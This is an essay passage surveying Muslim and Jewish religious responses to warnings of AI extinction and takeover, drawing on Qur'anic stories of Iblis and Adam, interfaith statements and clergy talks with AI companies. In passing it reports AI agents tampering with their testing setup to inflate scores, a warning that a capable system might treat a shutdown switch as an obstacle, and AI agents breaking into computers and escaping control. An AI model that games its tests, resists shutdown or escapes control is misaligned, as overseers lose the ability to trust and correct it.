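Other Muslim writers discuss the danger of AI without connecting it to signs of the Hour. They mostly draw on the Qur'an's account of creation, in which God tells the angels that he will place a khalifa, a steward or vicegerent, on the earth (2:30). The angels ask whether he will put someone there who spreads corruption and sheds blood, and God answers that he knows what they do not. He forms Adam from clay and orders the angels to bow to him. Iblis, the Qur'an's Satan, refuses because he thinks himself better. These writers use the story to warn against pride and to hold people responsible for the earth, and one also cites a verse that forbids people to bring ruin on themselves.

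### The pride of Iblis

Canadian Muslim Journal's *Humility or Hubris* (2026), an unsigned editorial of 29 November, makes the fullest use of Iblis. Its writers claim no religious office and issue no ruling. The editorial responds to lectures that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto earlier that month, in a series that Geoffrey Hinton organises. Christiano helped invent the training method that taught chatbots to give useful answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. The editorial reports his remark that most of his listeners were more likely to die in an AI accident than from any other cause. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes the same remark, along with Christiano's view that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

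The editors also report that Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at roughly 10% if development continues unchecked. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a range of 10% to 20%, and in it Hinton adds that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The editors omit that caveat but include Christiano's reminder that the figures are estimates and that people can still change the outcome.

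They then cite Christiano's warning that the risk of an "AI takeover" is high over the next three years and meaningful even over the next six to twelve months. They omit his numerical estimate, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems "call the shots" on Earth and neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them. This definition does not require extinction or any deaths, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover.

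The editors describe two paths for AI, one angelic and one satanic, and say they don't think computers are supernatural. For the angelic path they quote Qur'an 16:49–50, where the angels "are free from arrogance" and do as God commands. They use the verses to show that great power can go with humility. Their examples are AI that detects diseases early, helps newcomers with a language and spares community workers their paperwork. But an obedient AI system obeys whoever runs it, not God as the angels do. Obedience alone also doesn't make a servant harmless, since angels in the Qur'an come to destroy the people of Lot on God's orders.

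The satanic path begins with Qur'an 38:76, where Iblis refuses to bow to Adam, saying "I am better than him" because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. The editors take the verse to show that Iblis fell through pride, not a lack of intelligence. They connect it with Hinton's remark that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things". This is their best use of scripture, because it counters the assumption that a superintelligence would be good because it was clever.

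The editors point out that supporters of superintelligence talk of defeating death and building paradise on earth, and they respond with Qur'an 20:120, in which Satan offers Adam the Tree of Immortality and "a kingdom that does not waste away". The offer is a trick, and Adam and his wife lose the garden they already had. The verse can't show that the companies' promises are false, but it describes people who risk what they have for something they don't need.

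The last quotation, 96:6–7, says that people overstep every limit when they see themselves as self-sufficient. The editors apply it to AI agents that tampered with their own testing setup in summer 2026 to inflate their scores, and to Christiano's warning that a far more capable system might treat a shutdown switch as another obstacle. But the verse is about human beings, and an AI agent can cheat on a test or resist shutdown without having a high opinion of itself. The verse fits the laboratories better, since they keep building more powerful systems before they know how to control them.

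The editors liken Iblis sometimes to the companies, sometimes to anyone who judges human worth by computing speed, and sometimes to the machine itself, without settling on one. The choice matters because a preacher can urge humility on engineers but not on software. The editors also discuss the takeover in terms of making humans "feel obsolete", and answer that human dignity comes from moral responsibility, consciousness and the spirit God breathed into people. That answer may reassure someone who feels worthless beside a machine, but it does not help prevent a takeover.

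Their practical proposals suit the danger better. They support Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's call for global limits on superintelligence. They also want independent safety audits and a say for people outside Silicon Valley, including faith communities. Christiano was blunter about the laboratories' work on AI algorithms and, according to Constantin, thinks "they should stop that right now".

### Adam's replacements

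Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* puts more emphasis on humanity's role as khalifa. The essay seems to have been written soon after a July 2025 forum that it mentions. Its author, a Moroccan-American professor emeritus at the University of New England in the United States, mentions no training in Islamic law. He writes that many people in the centres of technology believe humanity is "on the verge of extinction", by which he means deliberate replacement by machines.

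His history comes from *The Religion of Technology* by David Noble, who traced modern technology to a Christian hope of undoing the Fall. Augustine had considered manual work a distraction from devotion, but medieval Benedictine monks came to see it as a way to restore the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Later scholars and scientists wanted to regain Adam's power over nature, and Robert Boyle thought they might surpass him. Descartes imagined thinking without a body. The professor places AI's pioneers at the end of this line. Marvin Minsky called the brain a "meat machine", and the mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted in the early 1990s that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and soon end the human era. Elon Musk has since compared humanity's role in creating digital superintelligence to that of a bootloader, the small program that starts up a computer.

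The professor contrasts this hope with the Qur'an's story of Adam. God forgives Adam and Eve for approaching the tree and sends them to earth, where they will live, die and be raised again. The professor writes that God intends this condition for humans, so Muslims have no reason to try to restore a perfect Adam through technology. God also chose creatures of mud, rather than angels made of light, as his viceregents. The professor calls the attempt to replace humans with immortal machines "a grave form of disbelief" and compares the machines to Satan, who refused to bow to Adam. He calls Satan a "fallen angel", which is closer to Christian teaching than to the Qur'an. The Qur'an describes Iblis as one of the jinn (18:50), though some early commentators counted him among the angels.

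The professor doesn't say whether using AI is haram (forbidden), and invites Muslim scholars to give their opinions. A mufti might find the question too broad, because the argument condemns a goal that a hospital using AI to read scans doesn't share. The professor also worries that Muslim governments don't know about the goal. Morocco's prime minister had called for an AI with "a Moroccan DNA", which the professor considers a laudable aim that overlooks the technology's purpose.

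The essay gives Muslims a reason to reject the replacement of humanity even if it were painless and perfectly controlled, which safety engineers don't try to do. It is much weaker as evidence that extinction is coming. The origin of an idea doesn't determine whether a machine can kill people, and the accident that Christiano fears could happen in a laboratory where nobody wants to replace humanity. Vinge's thirty years also ran out in 2023 without a superintelligence. The professor presents a few writers' hopes as a growing consensus, although the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

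### The verse against ruin

Lawal Ibraheem Olaniyi, a mechanical engineering graduate in Nigeria, bases his warning on a commandment. His essay in Al Hakam, a newspaper of the Ahmadiyya community, apparently dates from February 2025, since he writes that Donald Trump took office "last month". Most Muslim authorities do not accept Ahmadis as Muslims and would give the essay no weight, but they revere the verse he relies on as much as he does.

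The verse reads "cast not yourselves into ruin with your own hands". Most editions of the Qur'an number it 2:195, but Al Hakam gives 2:196 because Ahmadis count the opening formula, "In the name of God", as the first verse of a chapter. Olaniyi takes it as a warning that humanity must not orchestrate its own destruction. He compares AI development to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and recalls that J. Robert Oppenheimer deeply regretted the bomb's effects. Olaniyi thinks history may be about to repeat itself, since AI's pioneers are now raising concerns. He cites Hinton, who called unregulated AI an existential threat, and Bengio, who said all the catastrophic scenarios involve AI agents.

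In its original setting, the verse tells believers to spend money in God's cause. In a well-known report, the Prophet's companion Abu Ayyub explains that "ruin" meant staying at home to look after one's property instead of fighting. But jurists have long applied the words more widely, and modern fatwas cite them against smoking. Olaniyi's reading therefore has precedent, though he extends a rule about individuals and communities to the whole species. A prohibition also presupposes that people are able to do what it forbids. However, the verse doesn't say how far the ruin can go, so it can't show that God would let people destroy everyone.

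Olaniyi also quotes 2:205, about a man who gains authority and then destroys "the crops and the progeny". He applies it to the superpowers and asks them to reflect on what they do. This verse may suit his purpose better than 2:195, because it blames the powerful and mentions the loss of future generations. The command in 2:195 is addressed to everyone, but very few people can build or stop a superintelligence.

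The comparison with the bomb is imperfect because, as the professor in Assahifa points out, nuclear bombs "do not drop themselves on people", whereas AI can act without regard to our wishes. Olaniyi's proposals mostly suit a weapon that people control. He wants developers to document their systems, governments to monitor companies, and international law to ban the use of AI in war, with sanctions on countries that disobey. He quotes Bengio on the danger of agents but doesn't ask anyone to limit them. He also cites the head of the Ahmadiyya community, the caliph Mirza Masroor Ahmad, whose advice was about more ordinary matters. The caliph stressed human oversight and told followers to check what AI writes, after an example in which it had mistranslated a sentence.

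### Whether God's decree rules out a self-inflicted end

Olaniyi also quotes 30:8, in which God creates the heavens and the earth "for a fixed term", to encourage the study of nature. A reader might find the verse more reassuring and infer that people can't cut the term short, but Olaniyi doesn't make that argument. He follows 30:8 with the verse on ruin and another on the two roads of good and evil, from which he concludes that people have free will.

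Three years before his lecture on the signs of the Hour, Omar Suleiman used prophecy to reassure his congregation. In *AI and ChatGPT*, a khutbah given on 5 May, Suleiman (2023) said that "the world is not going to end by robots", because all the signs that the Prophet described must still come to pass. He didn't believe that the Dajjal was a robot or that Silicon Valley was producing Gog and Magog. No other Muslim preacher covered here appeals to prophecy so plainly against an AI apocalypse. Suleiman spoke six weeks after the pause letter and 25 days before company heads signed the statement on extinction, so he was responding to a general mood of "doom and gloom", not to their warning.

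He added in the same passage that "a lot can happen from now until then", and asked his listeners to approach AI with a constant ethical framework. His position is therefore that AI can do great harm but can't end the world before its time. He also noted that, in the reports about the end, people's technologies fail and they go back to living in a rudimentary way. Muslims who still do things by hand for God's sake may then have an advantage. He didn't say what would make the technologies fail.

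The American scholar Yasir Qadhi, who studied in Medina and at Yale, discusses extinction only near the end of *Is Artificial Intelligence Harmful for the Future of Islam*, a lecture of about 26 minutes that he gave to his congregation, apparently in the spring of 2024. He calls this final point "truly terrifying". He says AI might make logical choices that take no account of ethics, and some of them "might even bring about types of destructions to human species". The video also opens with this sentence as a trailer, which makes it more prominent than it was in the lecture. Qadhi illustrates the danger with an Isaac Asimov novel whose title he can't quite remember. He wonders whether earlier generations were wiser to live simply, and says that God knows the right answer, thereby admitting that he doesn't. He doesn't suggest that God will prevent the destruction.

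Fawzia Rashid, the Bahraini columnist who blames Satan's followers for AI, comes closest to holding both views. In her column of 21 September 2026, she called the possible end of humanity the harshest consequence that people might suffer from AI, and thought that someone appeared to intend it. Two weeks later, she described the human being as God's khalifa, whom God rewards or punishes in the hereafter for his free choices. She added that people also face the consequences of their choices in this life. She leaves everything in God's hand, but doesn't say that he will shield people from what they choose.

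| Author or outlet | Date | Does extinction come up? | Does God's decree rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleiman | 5 May 2023 | Yes, as a robot apocalypse | Yes, until the signs have come |
| Qadhi | Probably spring 2024 | Yes, briefly | He doesn't say so |
| Olaniyi | Probably February 2025 | Yes, as self-destruction | No, people have free will |
| Assahifa | July 2025 or later | Yes, as planned replacement | The author doesn't say so |
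| Rashid | September and October 2026 | Yes | Unclear, since all is in God's hand |
| Canadian Muslim Journal | 29 November 2026 | Yes | The editors don't say so, and hold that the outcome depends on safeguards |

Both sides can find some support in the Qur'an. Three verses after the boast that the Canadian editors quote, Iblis asks God to spare him until the resurrection, and God grants him a reprieve until an appointed time. This is probably the source of Rashid's belief that Iblis will have people to trick until then. But according to 35:16, God could do away with humanity if he willed and bring forth a new creation. That verse describes God's power, not his plan, so Suleiman could accept it and still trust the signs. It does rule out the idea that God must keep humanity alive because he needs it.

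Even a Muslim who shares Suleiman's certainty has no reason to oppose precautions. When the caliph Umar turned back from Syria in the seventh century because of a plague, one of his commanders asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree. Umar replied that he was fleeing from God's decree to God's decree. On this reasoning, a law that stops a dangerous project is as much part of God's decree as the danger is. God may have planned to preserve humanity through people who took the warning seriously.

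### Surveillance, war and dependence

None of these writers explicitly calls the extinction warning a distraction, but several give more attention to harms that are already happening. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, comes closest to the distraction argument in *The Future and the Artificial* (2024). The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published the essay on 26 September 2024 in a series on religious views of a good future with AI. Chaudhary never discusses extinction. He groups together the "most enthusiastic (or fearful)" forecasters of superintelligence and argues that the spread of AI through society is a problem even if they are wrong.

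Chaudhary makes his case with two stories about Moses. In the first, Pharaoh's sorcerers make their staffs and ropes look like living snakes, and the illusion helps keep a tyrant in power. Chaudhary compares AI engineers to the sorcerers because they make lifeless objects appear to have minds and hide the data centres and low-paid human labour behind the illusion. He quotes Quran 50:43, in which God says he gives life and death, to show that life belongs to God. The verse doesn't imply that a lifeless machine can't kill, and Chaudhary doesn't claim it does.

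In the second story, a man called al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their valuables and make a golden calf, which seems to low like a real one. Chaudhary compares this to companies that melt down humanity's art and writing into training data and use it to build a machine that people revere. Some people in Silicon Valley have adopted the motto "Accelerate or Die", which he thinks leaves everyone else to negotiate "the terms of the surrender". In his view, a good future is one where individuals and communities can still refuse AI without suffering for it.

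Qadhi says that Israel and China already use AI to recognise a face from one blurred picture, and that a government with the right database could follow a person anywhere. He says social media companies use AI to learn what holds each user's attention, so two neighbours can see different versions of the same war. He fears that a government could use this knowledge to change people's opinions, and that power will pass to corporations that work in extreme privacy. He also expects armies to let drones strike without a human decision. He believes international law requires that decision, but no treaty does.

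He began the lecture by describing his own dependence. He had spent the day without electricity and found twelve hours hard to manage. As an example of AI's benefits, he said that he answers messages while his Tesla drives.

Suleiman had raised the questions of war and dependence a year earlier. He contrasted precise medical technology, which saves lives, with precise military technology, which makes killing easier and more automatic and whose victims, he said, are disproportionately poor Muslims. He quoted a hadith in which the Prophet fears that worldly abundance, rather than poverty, will destroy his people as it destroyed earlier nations. His remedy was "a cultural resistance to dependency", a phrase he took from his reading on AI. He supported it with the Prophet's prayer for refuge from incapacity and laziness, and with the belief that God rewards effort as well as results, including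 each step taken to the mosque. He also thought competition was driving companies to release AI without guardrails, a major concern in the extinction warnings.

Interest in these nearer harms continued after Coxon's resignation. On 17 September 2026, while the warnings were still in the news, the Arabic site IslamOnline published a study of AI's ethical problems. Its summary lists privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity.

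A Muslim could use these texts to build a serious argument that the extinction warning distracts from surveillance and automated killing, which are happening now and often have Muslim victims. Hinton himself calls estimates of extinction wild guesses. Talk of an all-powerful machine, whether hopeful or fearful, also makes its owners look more important and its arrival look inevitable. People who have little political influence may reasonably use it to oppose the drones that already threaten them.

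The argument about where attention goes is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Chaudhary's comparison with the sorcerers worked better in 2024, when he could describe AI's agency as a simulation. The break-ins of 2026 did damage whether or not the agents' agency was real. The numbers are guesses, but Islamic law doesn't require certainty before acting against a grave harm, as the Yaqeen Institute's legal paper recognises. When a project's own builders say it might kill everyone, a steward can't excuse himself by saying that nobody knows the exact odds. The dead would also include everyone the other campaigns are trying to protect.

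Chaudhary's own principle, that people must be able to say no to AI, leads to much the same conclusion. Someone can refuse to own a smart speaker, and a town can refuse to install cameras, but nobody can opt out of an accident that kills everyone. For people to have that choice, it has to come before a company builds the dangerous system, and it has to bind every company. That amounts to the global limit on superintelligence that the Canadian editors support. Such a limit would still allow today's drones and face-recognition cameras, because neither needs a superintelligence. Muslims who also want protection from those will have to seek separate laws.

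## Religious statements and campaigns on advanced AI

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, a petition for the global limit that the Canadian editors support. Prominent Christians signed it immediately. Rabbis and imams have mostly acted in other ways, through a declaration from Rome, a conference in London, courses for clergy and private talks with AI companies. They have usually cited human dignity rather than survival as their reason.

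### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. An introductory paragraph gives reasons ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and "even potential human extinction". A person could therefore sign because of jobs or civil rights without believing that AI might kill everyone.

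Soon after the launch, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures. The total has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō.

The launch press release is Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. It names three faith leaders, all Christians: the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Moore called superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Kim warned against rushing to build machines that people can't control. The release also quotes the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose forecasts Michael Abraham had dismissed, but Harari does not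 speak for Judaism.

No rabbi or imam appears to have published a reason for signing. The many signatories probably include both rabbis and imams, but the institute did not present any to the press. Jews and Muslims have called for restraint separately. For example, Goldschmidt made a general plea for regulation, and the Canadian Muslim Journal supported limits on superintelligence.

The same pattern recurred in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website shows the logos of about forty organisations, including the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, but no specifically Jewish or Muslim body. The text, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the institute's call for a ban almost word for word. It also demands an off switch for powerful systems and rules out designs that copy themselves or resist shutdown. Gil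 Student asked for much the same off switch three months later.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the October statement skips the difficult part. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball thought enforcing such a ban would take a global organisation with practically unchecked power. Ball also doubted that existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce.

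Ball is right about enforcement, and a rabbi who shares the Netziv's distrust of central power would have the same misgivings. But Ball's objection counts for less against clergy than against legislators. A rabbi or imam, who has no special knowledge of how to inspect a data centre, can reasonably say that gambling with everyone's life is wrong and leave the inspections to others.

### The joint statement from Rome

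On 23 October 2025, the day after the institute launched its statement, Jewish and Christian leaders signed a joint statement on AI ethics at a summit in Rome hosted by the American Security Foundation. According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, the signatories included Kim and Moore, who had also signed the institute's statement. The Jewish signatories included Micah Goodman, an Israeli writer on Jewish thought at the Shalom Hartman Institute, and David Bashevkin, the rabbi behind 18Forty. Both have large audiences, but neither can commit a denomination to the statement.

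The statement starts from the belief that God made all people in his image, which gives them dignity, rights and a duty to look after the world. It sets out five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy and security, human dignity, and the common good. The signatories ask for independent evaluation of AI systems and protection for children, and refuse to "idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements".

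Near its end, the Rome text draws a "collective moral red line" that nobody should develop superintelligence until "we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". These conditions are so close to the institute's that one text probably drew on the other. The Rome version is looser, however, because it asks only that "we" agree, while the institute requires a broad scientific consensus. A government could claim to have met the Rome condition even if most researchers objected.

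The long passages that Christian Daily quotes do not mention extinction. The harms they list are unreliable answers, machines that override human judgement, discrimination, and systems that ignore nuance for efficiency. The signatories justify the red line by saying that AI can serve humanity only if it remains a tool. By that reasoning, superintelligence would be wrong even if everyone survived it, so the ban does not depend on any estimate of the risk. A library summary of the document, under the title *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025), omits superintelligence, which suggests that readers can easily miss the one clause relevant to the warnings.

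Nobody has published a reason for the absence of Muslims. The signatories introduce themselves as Jewish and Christian leaders, scholars and advocates, so the organisers evidently planned a statement by two religions. Doctrine is unlikely to have been the obstacle. The statement builds on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a list of principles that the Vatican issued in 2020, and *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026) reports that representatives of the other Abrahamic faiths later endorsed the Rome Call. Politics may have contributed, since the ceasefire in Gaza was only two weeks old. Richardson also reports David Zvi Kalman's view that recent conflicts and the wartime use of AI have affected how much attention Jewish leaders can give the subject, but Kalman was not talking about Rome.

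Richardson's paper, a May 2026 draft for the G20 Interfaith Forum, also shows how far ahead Christian groups are on this question. It reports that evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump in May 2025 to oppose autonomous, uncontrollable machines. Its section on Muslim concerns covers the right to refuse AI, the danger of nearly worshipping it, and its unreliability in religious rulings. The Jewish section covers human agency, dignity, children and the Sabbath. Neither section mentions extinction or superintelligence, although Richardson cautions that some entries rest on individual members' views because their religion has issued no formal statement.

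### Westminster, June 2023

Muslims and Jews had discussed AI together more than two years before the Rome summit. On 15 June 2023, sixteen days after the one-sentence extinction statement, more than 40 faith leaders, officials, academics and technologists met in the UK Houses of Parliament. The UK Forum for Peace and the Faraday Institute, a Cambridge centre for science and religion, turned the discussions into a handbook, *AI, Ethics & Faith*.

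The warnings came up there, but nobody quoted in the handbook focused on them. Nick Chatrath, a consultant, sorted opinion into "bloomers", who expect AI to bring prosperity after some disruption; "gloomers", who expect lost jobs and ethical nightmares; and "doomers", who fear that AI will run amok. He mentioned Sam Altman's fears and said that many business leaders and politicians were warning of existential risks. Chatrath and the two politicians who placed themselves on his scale all chose some version of bloomer. The handbook's list of risks covers fake news, jobs, terrorism and other crime, the environment, bias and human flourishing, but not extinction. Its discussion of terrorism considers a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon.

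The most senior Muslim in the handbook is Abdallah bin Bayyah, a Mauritanian jurist who leads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and chairs the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates. He said that AI could threaten life as "an uncontrolled weapon used against humanity". It is unclear whether he meant a machine that nobody commands or one that somebody directs. The quotation may come from a speech he gave at the Vatican in January 2023, in which case he wasn't responding to the pause letter, which came later.

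Bin Bayyah also cited a legal principle, the Prophet's saying that there should be neither harm nor the returning of harm. In his view, it restrains people who pursue wealth in the name of progress, and it protects researchers from interference only as long as their work does not harm others. A jurist could use that condition to justify halting a dangerous training run, though Bin Bayyah did not make that argument.

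Ramon Harvey, a lecturer at Cambridge Muslim College, used the Qur'an's account of the khalifa to ask whether a machine that could reason and act as if it were conscious might some day be responsible for its actions, and so have "stewardship in its own right". Most Muslim writers on AI use the same verses to reserve that role for humans. Harvey raised it only as a possibility, and he acknowledged that many Muslims hold that no machine can have a soul. But if a machine could be a steward, the verses alone would no longer show why replacing humanity was wrong, and the angels' worry about bloodshed would apply to the new steward too.

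Harris Bor, a barrister and rabbinic scholar at the London School of Jewish Studies, worried that people would voluntarily hand control to AI. Once machines know us better than we know ourselves, he asked, "how can we not want to follow them?" He proposed a Sabbath from AI, a time or place it may not enter, so that people could see where they were heading. A weekly day without AI would mainly help a household notice its dependence. Bor also thought that religious consumers could refuse to give machines their intimacy, and that developers with strong moral values would build better systems.

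Bor argued more urgently that people must examine their values now. He based this on the philosopher William MacAskill's idea of value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the world for an extremely long time. His reasoning also supports caution about extinction, which would be even harder to reverse.

The handbook's editors argue that religion can help with the alignment problem because somebody has to decide which goals and values AI should have. But engineers also have to make a system keep the values they choose for it, and Evan Hubinger was talking about this technical task when he admitted that Anthropic lacked a plan for superintelligence. Theologians have thought for millennia about which goals are good, but they have no method for making a neural network pursue them.

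As a result of the conference, the Abu Dhabi forum and the Faraday Institute agreed on 1 August 2023 to run more programmes and set up a commission on AI, faith and civil society.

### Courses for imams and pastors

Religious Voices and Responsible AI, a project that began in October 2025, brings the subject to ordinary congregations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) says that the two organisations will write courses for clergy, with discussion guides, short videos and reading lists. In the first year they planned to work with evangelical churches in Southern California and with mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, where many technology workers live. The pilot includes no synagogues. They also planned a website to show congregations how to comment on proposed rules.

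The Future of Life Institute funds the project. According to the announcement, the project will include material on AI safety and on how AI may manipulate believers. The announcement doesn't mention extinction or a ban on superintelligence. The institute has backed other religious projects, including one in Pakistan meant to combine traditional Islamic learning with knowledge of AI, and one for Christian and Muslim leaders in Africa. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a June 2026 meeting in Washington, where the team behind the institute's religious programme brought together clergy of several faiths and computer scientists. The discussion centred on Pope Leo's encyclical.

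A sceptic could object that the institute recruits clergy to a cause it has already chosen. It has campaigned against the race to build more powerful AI since the pause letter, and it now funds the people who teach pastors and imams about the subject. In its description of its project in India, it promises "pro-human AI visions" and a consensus statement, though the participants have not yet met. In the October press release, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the companies' path was out of step with what "religious leaders feel is right". The release named three Christians, which gave him little basis for speaking about religious leaders in general.

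The institute justifies the work on grounds of representation. In *Traditional Religions on AI Futures*, it says that about 84% of people follow a traditional religion and complains that their views are largely absent from strategic decisions about AI. That is a good reason to invite clergy, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be free to disagree.

The published results suggest that contributors are independent of the institute, which ran Yaqub Chaudhary's essay even though it leaves out extinction. A rabbi writing in the Arizona Jewish Post's *Post-Its* column in 2025 is similarly independent as a reader. The rabbi quotes the "chillingly named" institute's warning that AI "could also eradicate us", then turns to Genesis, where God puts the first human in the garden to till and tend it. The rabbi concludes that people are uniquely placed to "steward and nurture this technology", which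 stops well short of prohibiting its most advanced form.

The objection is strongest when clergy sign a text that campaigners drafted, and weakest when they write their own. Funding can still influence which topics a mosque discusses, so congregations ought to know who paid for the course. An imam who takes part will also be better able to judge the warnings, including the institute's.

### Talks with Anthropic and OpenAI

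In April 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the first gathering of the Faith-AI Covenant, an initiative based on the idea that religious communities have something to teach AI companies. Joseph Potasnik, an Orthodox rabbi who runs the New York Board of Rabbis, spoke there and later repeated his remarks to Jewish Insider. He quoted Moses' last address to the Israelites, in which God sets life and death before them and tells them to choose life so that they and their offspring may live. He also cited the forbidden tree in Eden and warned that "knowledge without guardrails" can be very dangerous.

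Moses' words would suit an extinction warning well, since they make the survival of future generations depend on a choice. Potasnik used them more broadly, and his published remarks mention neither extinction nor any particular guardrail. His audience included employees of the people who make the largest decisions about AI. Kalman had complained two years earlier that those decision-makers seldom consult rabbis.

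Mordechai Lightstone, the Chabad rabbi who directs a New York group for Jews in technology, warned in a blog post, not at the gathering, that people who ascribe emotions, consciousness or a soul to AI "risk transforming a sophisticated instrument into an idol". He advocates for the technology and wants people to treat it as an immensely powerful tool. His warning guards against misplaced reverence more than against harm from AI itself, because the idols mocked in the Psalms cannot feel with their hands or walk with their feet, while AI agents can already break into other people's computers.

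Anthropic also held its own meetings that spring. Christian leaders came for two days in March, and several weeks later the company invited guests from smaller American religious groups, including Jews, Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs and Latter-day Saints. Mois Navon, who doubts the horror scenarios, attended a closed meeting in April and described it to ynet. Kalman also went to an April meeting, probably the same one. He had promised to keep the discussions private, but wrote afterwards that he had arrived sceptical and left hopeful.

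The Muslims at these meetings remain anonymous. Jewish Insider names no Muslim at the Faith-AI Covenant and describes the Muslim participation at Anthropic's second meeting only as "Islamic", in a list of traditions. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic heard from a jurist, an imam or an academic, or whether any Muslim participant asked about extinction.

| Initiative | Date | Jewish figures | Muslim figures | Does extinction come up? |
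|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster conference | June 2023 | Bor | Harvey, Chaudhary; bin Bayyah quoted | Briefly, as the "doomer" view |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | No rabbi in the press release | No imam in the press release | Yes, in the introduction |
| Rome joint statement | October 2025 | Goodman, Bashevkin | None | Not in the published extracts |
| Religious Voices project | From October 2025 | None in the pilot | Mosques on the US West Coast | Not in the announcement |
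| Faith-AI Covenant | April 2026 | Potasnik | None named | Not in Potasnik's published remarks |
| Anthropic's second meeting | Spring 2026 | Navon, probably Kalman | Present but unnamed | Unknown, since the talks were private |

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, distrusts such talks. "At best it's a distraction," she told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and at worst they divert attention from what really matters. Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison to American religious groups, saw "some aspect of PR" in the meetings, but he also thought that the companies were belatedly recognising a moral obligation and that some of their staff were asking earnest questions.

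A further objection is that a company can cite its meetings with rabbis and imams as evidence of good intentions, even if it changes nothing. Private meetings make this easier, because the public can't compare the advice with what the company did. Some advisers also have a financial interest. Zvika Krieger, a rabbi in Berkeley who used to direct responsible innovation at Facebook, is a paid consultant for technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Jewish Insider that he is often the only person in Jewish discussions of AI who has worked at a technology company, so he is often the person best placed to explain the industry to the others.

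Attending a meeting doesn't have to mean approval, though. Navon criticised Anthropic directly and then in a national newspaper. Religious groups can also support a company's decision without endorsing the company, as American Catholic ethicists did in March 2026 when they filed a court brief backing Anthropic's refusal to allow lethal autonomous weapons. Clergy who stay away will not influence the companies' staff, some of whom could refuse to build something.

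The more serious weakness is that the companies ask for advice about the character of their chatbots, such as Claude, for which Anthropic has written a long "constitution" of values. Alex Pascal, who advised Biden on AI policy and now directs a research centre at Harvard, wants religious leaders to ask first whether more powerful AI should be built and who should decide. He told Jewish Insider that increasingly powerful general-purpose AI is "not inevitable" and that a very few people should not hold the power to design and deploy it. A rabbi who helps to refine Claude's character without asking whether Anthropic should build its successor has accepted the company's agenda. The rabbi could raise both subjects, but a company that has promised investors more powerful models has little reason to invite discussion of the second.

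### Hollander's call for Jewish advocacy

Hollander made the clearest appeal for Jewish political action on 13 November 2026, in an opinion article for eJewishPhilanthropy, a news site read by people who run and fund Jewish organisations. He says Jewish classes and sermons on AI mostly ask what it means to be human, or how synagogues and schools can use the technology. He considers both subjects worthwhile but argues that recent events oblige Jews to ask what responsibility they have for making AI safe and what they can do about it. Hollander wants the Jewish community to campaign, whereas Shmuel, who had complained of similar priorities in the "upside-down" essay, was asking rabbis to think.

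He begins with harm to individuals, citing a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study linking heavy AI use to weaker cognitive functioning, cases of children who turned to chatbots for mental health support and died by suicide, evidence that AI companions damage relationships, and predictions of drastic job losses. He then turns to the control of AI, using as his main example the July attack on Hugging Face, which he connects with the alignment problem.

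Hollander also points out that the heads of two leading companies, Altman and Dario Amodei, have called on governments to respond to the danger of advanced AI escaping human control. He describes them as "two Jews leading the AI frontier". Amodei warned at the UN Security Council in September that people could use AI to make biological weapons or mount complex cyberattacks, and that advanced models could escape control, damage social infrastructure and threaten national security. Hollander adds that self-improving AI systems would make these problems worse. The outcomes Amodei listed fall short of extinction, but Hollander's case for regulation doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, since a cyberattack that nobody can stop would be reason enough.

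He argues that Jews have mobilised before for causes that affect all of humanity, and he names human rights, civil rights, reproductive rights and the climate crisis. The comparison answers the objection that AI safety is not a Jewish issue, since Jews have mobilised over climate change, which is not specifically Jewish either. It is less helpful as a guide to action, because the rabbis who marched for civil rights in the 1960s could see the injustice and knew which laws they wanted. Reproductive rights have also divided Jews, with liberal movements campaigning for them and many Orthodox groups keeping their distance. AI safety might divide them less, since no Jewish movement has a doctrine against keeping machines under human control.

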